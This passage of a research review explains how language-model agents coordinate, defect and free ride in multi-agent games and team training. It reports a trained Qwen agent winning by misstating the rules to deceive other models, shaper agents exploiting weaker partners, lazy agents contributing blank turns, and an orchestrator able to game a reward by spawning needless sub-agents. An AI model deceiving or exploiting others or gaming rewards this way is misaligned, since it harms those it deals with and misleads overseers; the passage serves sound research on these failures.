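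*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) reported a limit on group size in a different game. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. The program repeatedly picks an agent, shows it the other agents' current opinions and prompts it to choose one. Agents have no memory and earn no reward for agreeing.

Let m be the difference between the two opinions' shares, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone holds the first opinion. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion fitted the curve

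P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

De Marzo and colleagues measure how strongly an agent follows the majority with a number β, which they call the majority force. If β is below 1, any majority tends to dissolve. Above 1, a lasting majority forms, but full agreement requires β to be greater than about ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents.

When everyone agrees, the curve gives each agent a probability of roughly e^(−2β) of choosing the other opinion. The expected number of dissenters is therefore N e^(−2β), which equals one at the second threshold, β = ½ ln N. This threshold is about 1.15 for ten agents, 2.3 for 100 and 3.45 for 1,000.

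For most models, β also fell as the list of opinions got longer, so agents followed the majority less in larger groups, even though larger groups need a higher β to agree. β fell below the required threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are all old now, so the sizes are probably a poor guide to current ones. The change was abrupt in practice, because the expected time to reach agreement grows slowly with N below the size where β crosses the threshold and exponentially above it.

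"Coordination" here means unanimity, so the limit is less dramatic than it sounds. With β = 2, the formula implies that about 98% of a very large group would share an opinion, even though the group would almost never be unanimous. The remaining 2% may be harmless in an opinion poll, but not in a group of robots that must all keep to the same side of a corridor.

The naming game had no comparable limit at 200 agents, plausibly because the amount each agent reads does not grow with the population. A naming-game agent reads about five past rounds, whereas an agent in De Marzo and colleagues' game has to read a list that gets longer as agents are added. The models had little trouble with simple counting tasks of similar length, so the problem seems to lie in how they respond to a long list of opinions rather than in counting them.

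### Guessing a number together

The number of agents also matters when each agent has to allow for what the others will do. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models playing a group game with earlier data from groups of two to 17 people. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see each other's guesses. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much.

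The table gives the average number of rounds players needed when they learned the size of the error. Games ended after 15 rounds, so a score of 15 means no game was solved earlier. The language models reasoned in writing before each guess.

| Players | 2–3 | 4–7 | 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

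DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as people, but the others struggled even in groups of four to seven. To see why size is a problem here, suppose that each of n players corrects a fraction c of the group's error. The next error is then

new error = (1 − nc) × old error

If each player corrects a quarter of the group's error each round (c = 1/4), four players hit the target in one round. Six players overshoot by half the original error, but each later overshoot is smaller. Eight players alternate forever between equal errors on either side of the target, and with nine the error grows every round. With n players, the group's total starts swinging from one side of the target to the other once nc exceeds 1, which gives plenty of warning before the group fails at nc = 2, even though no individual has changed its behaviour.

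Groups of people corrected about 77% of the error on average and approached the target gradually, while groups of language models corrected about 139% and overshot it. Some people also kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players who had to coordinate. The share of people who did this rose from 4% in small groups to 19% in the largest, while no language-model agent ever did.

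Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for keeping its guess when it gave a sensible reason. The chance that it kept its guess rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups did best with intermediate versions of the model, since at least one member still has to change its guess. The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest available, and the training shows that the habit of switching guesses is easy to change. But the instability would affect any group whose members react too strongly to a shared signal.

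### Seeing a threshold before reaching it

Findings from small groups are most likely to hold in larger ones when the number of agents barely affects what each agent sees and how it responds. The drift to a shared name is a good example, as is conformity in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), where agents discuss a policy that 80% of them privately oppose. Between 55% and 65% conformed in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with no trend by group size. The prompts told dissenters what others supposedly believed and asked them to fit in, so most of the pressure to conform was present before the discussion began.

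Proportions measured in a small group may not hold in a larger one, even when the direction of the effect does. A word that wins 73% of runs with 24 agents may win every run with 1,000. Some quantities stabilise once the population is large enough. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention approached the mean-field value as populations grew from 100 to 10,000.

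The clearest sign of an approaching threshold is a steady change in the individual agent's response as the group grows. The group's score can look perfect until shortly before it collapses. In De Marzo and colleagues' game, checking only for agreement would have shown groups of 25 Llama agents coordinating quickly and groups of 150 splitting. Measuring the individual response, β, at several small sizes and comparing it with ½ ln N would have shown the two converging. Larger swings around a target and rapidly lengthening times to agreement are also useful warnings, and a benchmark designer can look for them by running the same game at four or five sizes.

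Researchers can also use measurements of individual agents to compute what a large group will do, instead of extending a trend line. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces each language model with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of its decisions. If all agents see the same overall figure, such as an inflation rate, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each agent sees its own noisy version of the figure, the error can stop shrinking, because the average response to different signals may differ from the response to the average signal. For a simulated economy with these private signals, Itkin calculated that forecasts of household spending would keep improving up to about 25,000 households, while forecasts of decisions about whether to work would stop improving at about 29 households.

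Forecasts can still go badly wrong over many rounds. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested a classical model in which agents move towards the average of their neighbours' opinions. The model predicted the next step reasonably well but got the group's final opinion wrong. Small errors tend to grow near the boundary between two outcomes, where a forecast would be most valuable.

Measurements used to predict a group's behaviour need to come from the conditions the group will face. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) asked an eight-billion-parameter model to judge factual claims in 31,824 separate queries, varying the mix of messages from other agents. Fukushima used the results to predict that groups of 32 agents could not settle on a wrong answer if each agent read fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average.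 The prediction failed, and even when 75% of agents started with the right answer, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the time.

The model's response to messages had been measured well enough, but each claim's wording also affected how inclined the model was to accept it before reading any messages. This effect was different for the claims in the group experiment than for the average claim in the earlier queries. Once Fukushima measured it for each claim, the same response to messages reproduced the group outcomes. Predictions made this way for a second model and eight claims matched the results in 15 of 16 conditions.

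## Whether reward training makes language models as selfish as small networks

Researchers have trained both small networks and language models to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using much the same learning rule. The comparison is a direct test of whether a dynamic found in small networks also appears in language models, which usually start this training with some willingness to cooperate.

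### Defection among small learners

Sandholm and Crites (1996) reported mixed results in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, though papers on language models often cite the study as evidence that independent learners end up always defecting. Every Q-learner they tested found the best way to play against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. All of them had difficulty against another Q-learner. The ones that did best remembered more past rounds, explored for longer and stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network.

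Policy-gradient learning gives a cleaner result. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) trained pairs of agents whose policies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each agent followed the exact gradient of its own expected reward. In 50 training runs from random starting points, the agents ended up defecting with high probability.

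Foerster and colleagues attributed this to agents treating their partners as a fixed part of the environment. Their remedy, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), was an early form of opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An independent learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the partner's next learning step, and takes into account its own influence on that step. Its update is

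Δθ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ is agent 1's step size and η is its partner's. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner changes, and the second derivative measures how agent 1's behaviour affects the direction of the partner's learning.

For example, suppose two players choose the trigger strategy with probabilities p and q and otherwise always defect, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.6 chance of another round. Player one's ordinary gradient is 2q − 1, so if both probabilities start at one quarter, the players learn to defect. LOLA adds 2η(4 + 2p) to this gradient. At one quarter the total is −0.5 + 9η, which favours cooperation whenever η is above 1/18. In the one-round game, the extra term has the opposite sign, because the more likely a player is to cooperate, the more its partner gains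 by defecting. LOLA can therefore sustain cooperation here only if the agents remember what their partners did.

In the repeated game, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. A later method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), learns to influence a partner over many learning steps without a formula for how the partner learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), M-FOS agents rediscovered extortion, which theorists had first described only in 2012. This strategy makes cooperation the partner's best reply while the extorting agent keeps most of the gains.

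### Three games for language models

Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether language models also drift to defection in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They used three games, each with two players and ten rounds:

- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt never names the game, and the actions are "A" and "B", which makes it harder for a model to rely on what it has read about the game.
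- Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players can see all the values. If their requests for an item exceed the supply, they share it in proportion to what they asked for.
- Trust-and-Split, in which players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each, then submit their requests. Both hands are revealed afterwards, along with any lies.

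In the splitting games, greed lowers the players' combined score. If only the player with the winning hand asks for the coins, that player earns 100 points. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. The winning hand switches between players from round to round, so cooperative players average 50 points each and greedy players 27.5.

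The training method was a multi-agent version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models with rewards. Each player learns only from its own reward, so this is independent learning. The method makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it led to more reward than expected. To estimate what to expect, Piche and colleagues ran K copies of each game with the same random seed, so that players in every copy had the same hands or item values. The advantage in copy k is

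Aₖ = Gₖ − (average of G over the other K − 1 copies)

where G is the discounted reward from that point onwards. If four copies return 20, 30, 30 and 40 points, the last has an advantage of about 13. Because chance events are the same in all four, the difference comes from what the players did.

Piche and colleagues trained models with four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All ended at or near the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started above that level and drifted down. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly learned to earn more than greedy players before their cooperation collapsed. Someone who had stopped training at that point would have concluded that reward teaches language models to cooperate. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

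By the end of training, agents in Split No-Comm asked for as much as possible of every item, including those worth more to their partners. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, training can end in cooperation as well as defection, so the models' initial tendency to cooperate might have led them to a cooperative outcome. It probably failed to do so because their cooperation depended too little on what their partner did. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time whatever happens, defecting earns an average of 1.9 more points per round and doesn't reduce later rewards. A model can therefore be generous in its first game and still start from a point where training leads to defection.

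### Exploiting a model that cannot learn

Piche and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against larger models that stayed fixed. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the Qwen agent did badly at first but began exploiting its opponent after about 50 training steps. It took about 150 steps to begin exploiting GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from 2025. The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run, which took about 56 hours on one GPU and cost $300 in API fees.

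The Qwen agent sometimes won by misstating the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. GPT-5 nano also accepted them, though probably not because it was too generous. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models in 38 games and found that GPT-5 nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model.

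A researcher familiar with small networks would have expected the trained agent to become greedier. But players in a matrix game can't send messages, so that benchmark couldn't have shown that the agent would lie about the rules, or how much harm it would do. Both victims were using little reasoning, and stronger models might catch the lie.

### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. In ordinary policy-gradient learning, agent 1 weights each action by its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

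A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ, summed over all earlier rounds k

A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the current round. The sum is agent 1's own record so far, weighted toward recent rounds. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term, and setting β = 0 reduces the method to independent learning.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and agent 1 can make a concession that loses it 1 point of advantage and gives its partner 3. If agent 1 had an advantage of 2 in the previous round, the extra term is 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2, or about 4.9. Subtracting the 1 point lost leaves a total of 3.9, so training makes the concession more likely. If agent 1's previous advantage was −2, the total is −5.9, and training makes the concession less likely. Agent 1 is therefore trained to be generous after being treated well but not after being treated badly.

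The formula assumes that the partner more often chooses actions with higher expected reward. It also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. That access is easy to arrange inside one laboratory, but not between competing companies.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 agents with eight random seeds in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents usually learned to play much like tit-for-tat. The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first.

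| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The score of 109.8 in Split No-Comm is about 86% of what full cooperation would earn. Greedy agents already earn 65%, so Advantage Alignment closed about three fifths of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation. Two of the eight seeds ended up greedy, which means the other six averaged about 119 points, or 93% of the maximum. The agents lost very little to greedy partners, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators.

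The final test was to train a new agent to exploit a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. In eight runs, the new agent learned to cooperate instead. This resembles a 1996 result by Sandholm and Crites, in which small learners came to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat player. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30 points, while constant defection earns 14.

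Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the splitting games, where a player has to judge whether a request or a message counts as defection.

### A shaper with one-word moves

In October 2025, a month before Piche and colleagues first released their paper, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found the same drift to defection with a different model and training method. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, they used a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, which chose each action by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". In 20-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two independently trained copies learned to defect against each other, earning exactly 1 point each per round.

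The team then replaced one copy with a shaper, trained using a method called ShapeLLM. The ordinary learner updates its parameters after every game, while the shaper updates only after a series of five games and tries to maximise its total reward over the whole series. The shaper can therefore learn which moves steer its partner's learning in ways that increase its own reward. Its prompt contains a running count of past outcomes, so it can follow how the partner is changing.

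They tried this in five games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins a point if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. In Chicken, a player who goes straight gains if the other swerves, but both lose heavily if neither swerves. The last row shows a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaper, but not its partner, gets a bonus for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
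|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's 3.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is close to the maximum of 4, which requires the partner to cooperate while the shaper defects. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By then the partner probably defected so rarely that it almost never received the higher reward for defecting.

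These results also show how weak the partner was. It could have guaranteed itself 1 point per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting, and an average of zero in Matching Pennies by choosing at random. A larger model, or one that reasons before each move, might be much harder to exploit.

Priors may matter more in games with two stable outcomes, such as the Stag Hunt. In that game, 90% of runs without a shaper ended with both models hunting hare, so pretraining did not reliably lead them to the better outcome. In Chicken, the prior decided which equilibrium the pair reached. In one control experiment, both players used the letters S and G for their moves, and the first player got its preferred outcome in four of five runs. When the second player used N and M instead, the second player got its preferred outcome every time, because the new letters had changed how the model played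 at the start.

### What had to be rebuilt

Both teams found, as experience with small networks would suggest, that independent learners drift to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and that taking account of a partner's learning can change the outcome. The earlier algorithms were harder to apply to language models. LOLA needs second derivatives, and Piche and colleagues rule it out because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. M-FOS requires one agent to play and a second to direct it. Its simpler successor, SHAPER, carries information between games in a recurrent network's internal state, which the transformers behind most language models lack, so Garcia Segura and colleagues moved that information into the prompt.

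Advantage Alignment needed less change, but it would have failed without two additions. Piche and colleagues replaced the usual network for estimating expected reward with their same-seed comparison. Without this comparison, the agents' score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41 to 27. They also made agents play half their games against earlier versions of themselves. Without these games, the score in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, the greedy level. Neither addition made much difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so testing on that game alone would not have shown that they were needed.

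The evidence for the remedy is also much narrower than the evidence for the failure. Advantage Alignment worked only on Qwen 2.5. When the team applied the same settings to a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began producing malformed text. Tuning the settings for Olmo might fix this. For now, a funder has good reason to trust a small benchmark's evidence that independent learning fails, but much less reason to trust its ranking of possible remedies.

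### Objections to the comparison

All the models that learned to defect were small, with two to eight billion parameters. The game's incentives don't depend on model size, but a larger model might start with a stronger tendency to reciprocate, or predict that its partner will retaliate. Either could cause training to lead to cooperation instead. Results from three model families make it unlikely that the drift toward defection is a quirk of one model, but much larger models could still behave differently.

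Both teams also trained their models lightly, freezing the original weights and adding low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices that adjust the model's behaviour. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, a rank-2 adapter like those of Garcia Segura and colleagues has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of four million. Garcia Segura and colleagues also penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour, as Piche and colleagues did in the two splitting games. The result is more worrying because so little training was enough to remove the models' cooperation.

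Piche and colleagues had one model play both sides, so both players always changed together. This can't fully explain their result, because Garcia Segura and colleagues got the same result with two separate learners.

The prompt presented the game as a matter of scoring points, but it stayed the same throughout training, so obeying it can't explain why the models' behaviour changed. The prompt may affect how far the selfishness spreads, since a model could learn to be selfish in games with points and stay cooperative elsewhere. Testing this would require giving the trained models social dilemmas that don't look like games.

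The games last only ten rounds, and players who know which round is the last have a reason to defect in it, and therefore in the round before it too. However, Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length instead, and their Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate in the ten-round games.

The restriction to two players is more serious. A player in a pair can punish a defector by withholding cooperation, but in a larger group this usually hurts everyone else too. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the Advantage Alignment formula to any number of agents by adding up the shaping terms for all the other agents. Whether this version would keep ten language models cooperating is an open question.

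### Other kinds of training

Most language models never train on the payoffs of a social dilemma, so their behaviour may have other causes. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models from seven families at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where players could see the last 40 rounds, the average cooperation rate was about 54% after pretraining, 14% after fine-tuning on examples and 10% after the last stage.

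Most of the fall in cooperation therefore came before any training on preferences or rewards. The pretrained models may not have been meaningfully cooperating, since they cooperated about half the time and the payoffs hardly changed that rate. The outcome resembles what happens to small networks under independent learning, but the cause is different. *CoopEval* (2026) cites the small-network results in a warning that models trained to reason are becoming less cooperative. The concern is reasonable, but the small-network results can't explain such a trend on their own, because training on mathematics or code involves no partner to exploit.

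The effect of memory also differs. Liu and colleagues found that showing a model 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of 8 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples and 11 after the last stage, compared with about 1 for pretrained models. Sandholm and Crites's older study might have suggested that more memory would help, because the Q-learners with longer histories did best. But a Q-learner can learn during training how to use a longer record, whereas the language models had to interpret it using patterns they had already learned.

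### Varied partners can prevent the drift

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that independent learning doesn't always end in defection, even among small networks. Weis and colleagues trained small sequence models, which read the whole history of a game, to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. With this mixture, a standard policy-gradient method led to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, or told the models who they were facing, the learners ended up in mutual defection.

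They explain this by the need to adapt to unfamiliar partners. A model that meets many strategies has to work out during the game how its partner behaves and respond to it. This makes it open to extortion, because a partner can reward it for cooperating and keep most of the gains. When two learners try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested these steps separately, using a second learning method that had also led to cooperation. They froze a model that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. They then trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

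Language models already adapt within a conversation, so Weis and colleagues suggest that training with varied partners could be a practical way to make them cooperate. But some kinds of variety aren't enough. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term still became greedy when they played half their games against earlier versions of themselves. Earlier versions of one agent probably differ from each other much less than random strategies do, though. A direct test would be to train a language model in the Prisoner's Dilemma with random fixed strategies as half of its partners. At the speed Piche and colleagues report for that game, each run would take about six hours on one GPU.

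## Free riding in teams that share a reward

Language models that each learned from their own reward gradually came to defect. Giving every agent in a team the same reward prevents any of them from gaining at a partner's expense. But when researchers did this with small networks, some agents stopped contributing because others were already earning the reward. The same can happen when language models train as a team.

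### One reward for two agents

Suppose two agents work on a problem, and both receive 1 if the team solves it and 0 if it doesn't. Agent A solves it 80% of the time without help, and agent B does nothing. If training subtracts the average reward of 0.8 from each reward, a success gives both agents an advantage of +0.2, which makes B's idleness more likely along with A's work. A failure gives both agents −0.8. For B these updates cancel out over many attempts, but each one credits or blames B for a result it didn't affect. Credit assignment is the task of working out which agents and actions earned a reward.

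Idling has a real advantage if B's first attempts to help get in the way. If B tries to help half the time, and the team succeeds in 80% of attempts when B is idle but only 70% when it tries, the average success rate is 75%. Idling then has an average advantage of +0.05 and trying has −0.05. B learns to stay idle, even if with practice it could have raised the team's success rate to 95%. The learning signal is also weak, because a single reward typically differs from the average by about 0.43.

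Peter Sunehag and colleagues described this trap for small networks in a 2018 paper and called the result a lazy agent. The trap resembles hare hunting in the Stag Hunt because a better outcome exists, but small steps from the current one don't lead to it.

The paper's remedy was value decomposition, which learns a separate value for each agent and trains these values to add up to the value for the whole team. QMIX, one of the methods that researchers tested on StarCraft, combines them more flexibly. Jakob Foerster and colleagues, who also developed LOLA, proposed a counterfactual baseline instead:

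Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)), summed over agent i's possible actions a′

Q(s, a) is the expected team reward for the joint action a in state s, and a₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' actions. The sum is the expected reward if agent i had resampled its action from its policy πᵢ. If nothing B does affects the result, Q is the same for all of B's actions, so B's advantage is zero in every attempt. Suppose A works half the time and the team never succeeds when A doesn't work. If the expected reward is 0.8 when A works, the average under A's policy is 0.4, so A's advantage for working is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

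The baseline doesn't depend on the action agent i took, so subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. It therefore can't help an agent B whose early attempts actually lower the success rate.

A third remedy uses the Shapley value, which is the average of what an agent adds to the team over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose A alone succeeds 80% of the time, B alone 50%, and both together 90%. A adds 80 percentage points if it joins first and 40 if it joins after B, so its share is the average, 60. B adds 50 points if it joins first and 10 if it joins after A, so its share is 30.

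### A partner that stops thinking

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a method for training two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems together. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns until they reach an answer. Both agents use the same network with different prompts, and every turn receives the same credit for the final result.

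The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the network's attention to everything the agent had written in one turn and checking how much this changed the predictions for the next turn. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while its partner's grew. The reasoning agent often returned a blank response, or just summarised or copied what its partner had written.

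On the 500 problems in MATH500, the trained 7-billion-parameter pair scored 74.4%, down from 75.0% before training. A prompt discouraging trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%. These differences amount to only a few problems, but the pattern is clearer in the averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
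| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, trained with the new method | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Training the pair with ReMA helped a little on average, but training a single agent helped more. The new method, Dr. MAMR, was the first in this comparison to make two agents perform better than one.

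Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training formula, which divides the update for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations start the same way and both succeed with an advantage of +1, one after two turns and the other after four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one, so training more strongly reinforces the choices that led to a quick finish. Conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns early in training, so this weighting would favour them.

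This explanation is incomplete. The paper argues that training also penalises failed short conversations less than failed long ones, but its formula implies the opposite, since −1/2 is a larger penalty than −1/4. GRPO measures each reward against the average for its group, so if short and long conversations succeed equally often, the rewards and penalties for each cancel out on average. The division can strengthen an existing advantage of short conversations, but it is hard to see how it could create one by itself.

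The experiments are better evidence that the division matters. Dr. MAMR removes it, adds a bonus for turns that influence the next turn, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. The full method scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The score fell to 47.9% with the division restored, 45.3% without the influence bonus, and 50.6% without restarts. ReMA's reward also collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not.

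The bonus averages an agent's contribution over many situations, an idea borrowed from the Shapley value. Generating new continuations for every turn would have taken too much computation, so the researchers averaged over turns with similar meanings in existing conversations. The bonus rewards influence whether or not it is useful, so a turn that misleads the partner can earn a large bonus. Only the reward for the final answer discourages this.

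### Solving the problem again without the partner

A more direct test of an agent's contribution is to remove it and try again. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, did this with a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. The basic credit for the Thinker is

Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone)

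If the Solver gets the answer right with or without the Thinker's help, the Thinker earns nothing. The same calculation can't be made for the Solver, because without it the team has no final answer. The Solver instead learns from a mixture of the team's result and its own result when working alone.

On MATH500, the counterfactual method beat a shared reward for all four models in the main comparison, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 team scored 75.4% with the shared reward and 77.6% with the counterfactual method. Across all five benchmarks, the method did better in 13 of 18 comparisons. But the same Qwen team fell from 57.5% to 45.0% on a small competition set, and with a different optimiser an Olmo 3 team fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on MATH500. The method also used more computation because it needed the extra solo answers.

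The gains are probably small partly because GRPO already subtracts an average reward from both versions, which leaves less noise for a counterfactual baseline to remove. Li and colleagues prove that their baseline reduces noise relative to no baseline under certain conditions, but they don't assume that these conditions always hold.

They also tried having each agent grade its own contribution and its partner's, a remedy that small networks could not have used. The grades shift the reward slightly, but it still depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct. On MATH500, three teams trained this way scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than with a plain shared reward.

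### A task that needs both agents

Shared rewards don't always produce lazy agents. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models to write Python programs together. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. The joint reward required both functions to be present and included a bonus if the main function used the helper properly.

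On problems chosen because they divide well, training raised the cooperation score from 24.0% to 83.7% and the share of tests passed from 40.1% to 71.2%. A single seven-billion-parameter model passed 66.7% after training. The bonus makes it impossible to say how much cooperation the test results alone would have produced.

An idle helper would have immediately reduced this team's reward, whereas ReMA's meta-thinking agent could often finish the problem without its partner. Liu and colleagues also found that the task mattered. Some problems in a standard programming set were too simple to divide, which encouraged empty cooperation, such as a main function that only wrapped the helper. Designers of a team benchmark can easily check whether every agent is needed by removing each one in turn and seeing whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the benchmark gives that agent no reason to work.

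### An orchestrator with a hundred helpers

The largest publicly described example of this kind of training is that of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model can act as an orchestrator, dividing a task among sub-agents that it creates and runs in parallel. According to Kimi's launch announcement, it can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for one task.

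Moonshot avoided much of the credit-assignment problem by training only the orchestrator. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in training, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations from its environment. Moonshot's stated reason is that the final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents did badly, and wrong even if some did well. Freezing the sub-agents also prevents them from learning to free ride.

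The orchestrator can still learn not to use its sub-agents. Moonshot calls this serial collapse and describes it as a common failure. To prevent it, the company trained the orchestrator on

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating sub-agents. An orchestrator could exploit it by creating many unnecessary ones, so the second term rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term is the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the final result counted.

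It also limited the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel stage. Extra sub-agents therefore help only if they shorten the longest job. Suppose a search takes one agent 100 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to divide it equally among ten sub-agents, the total is 11 critical steps. If one sub-agent gets 55 steps of work and the other nine get five each, the total is 56.

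In broad searches, the trained system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong items, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

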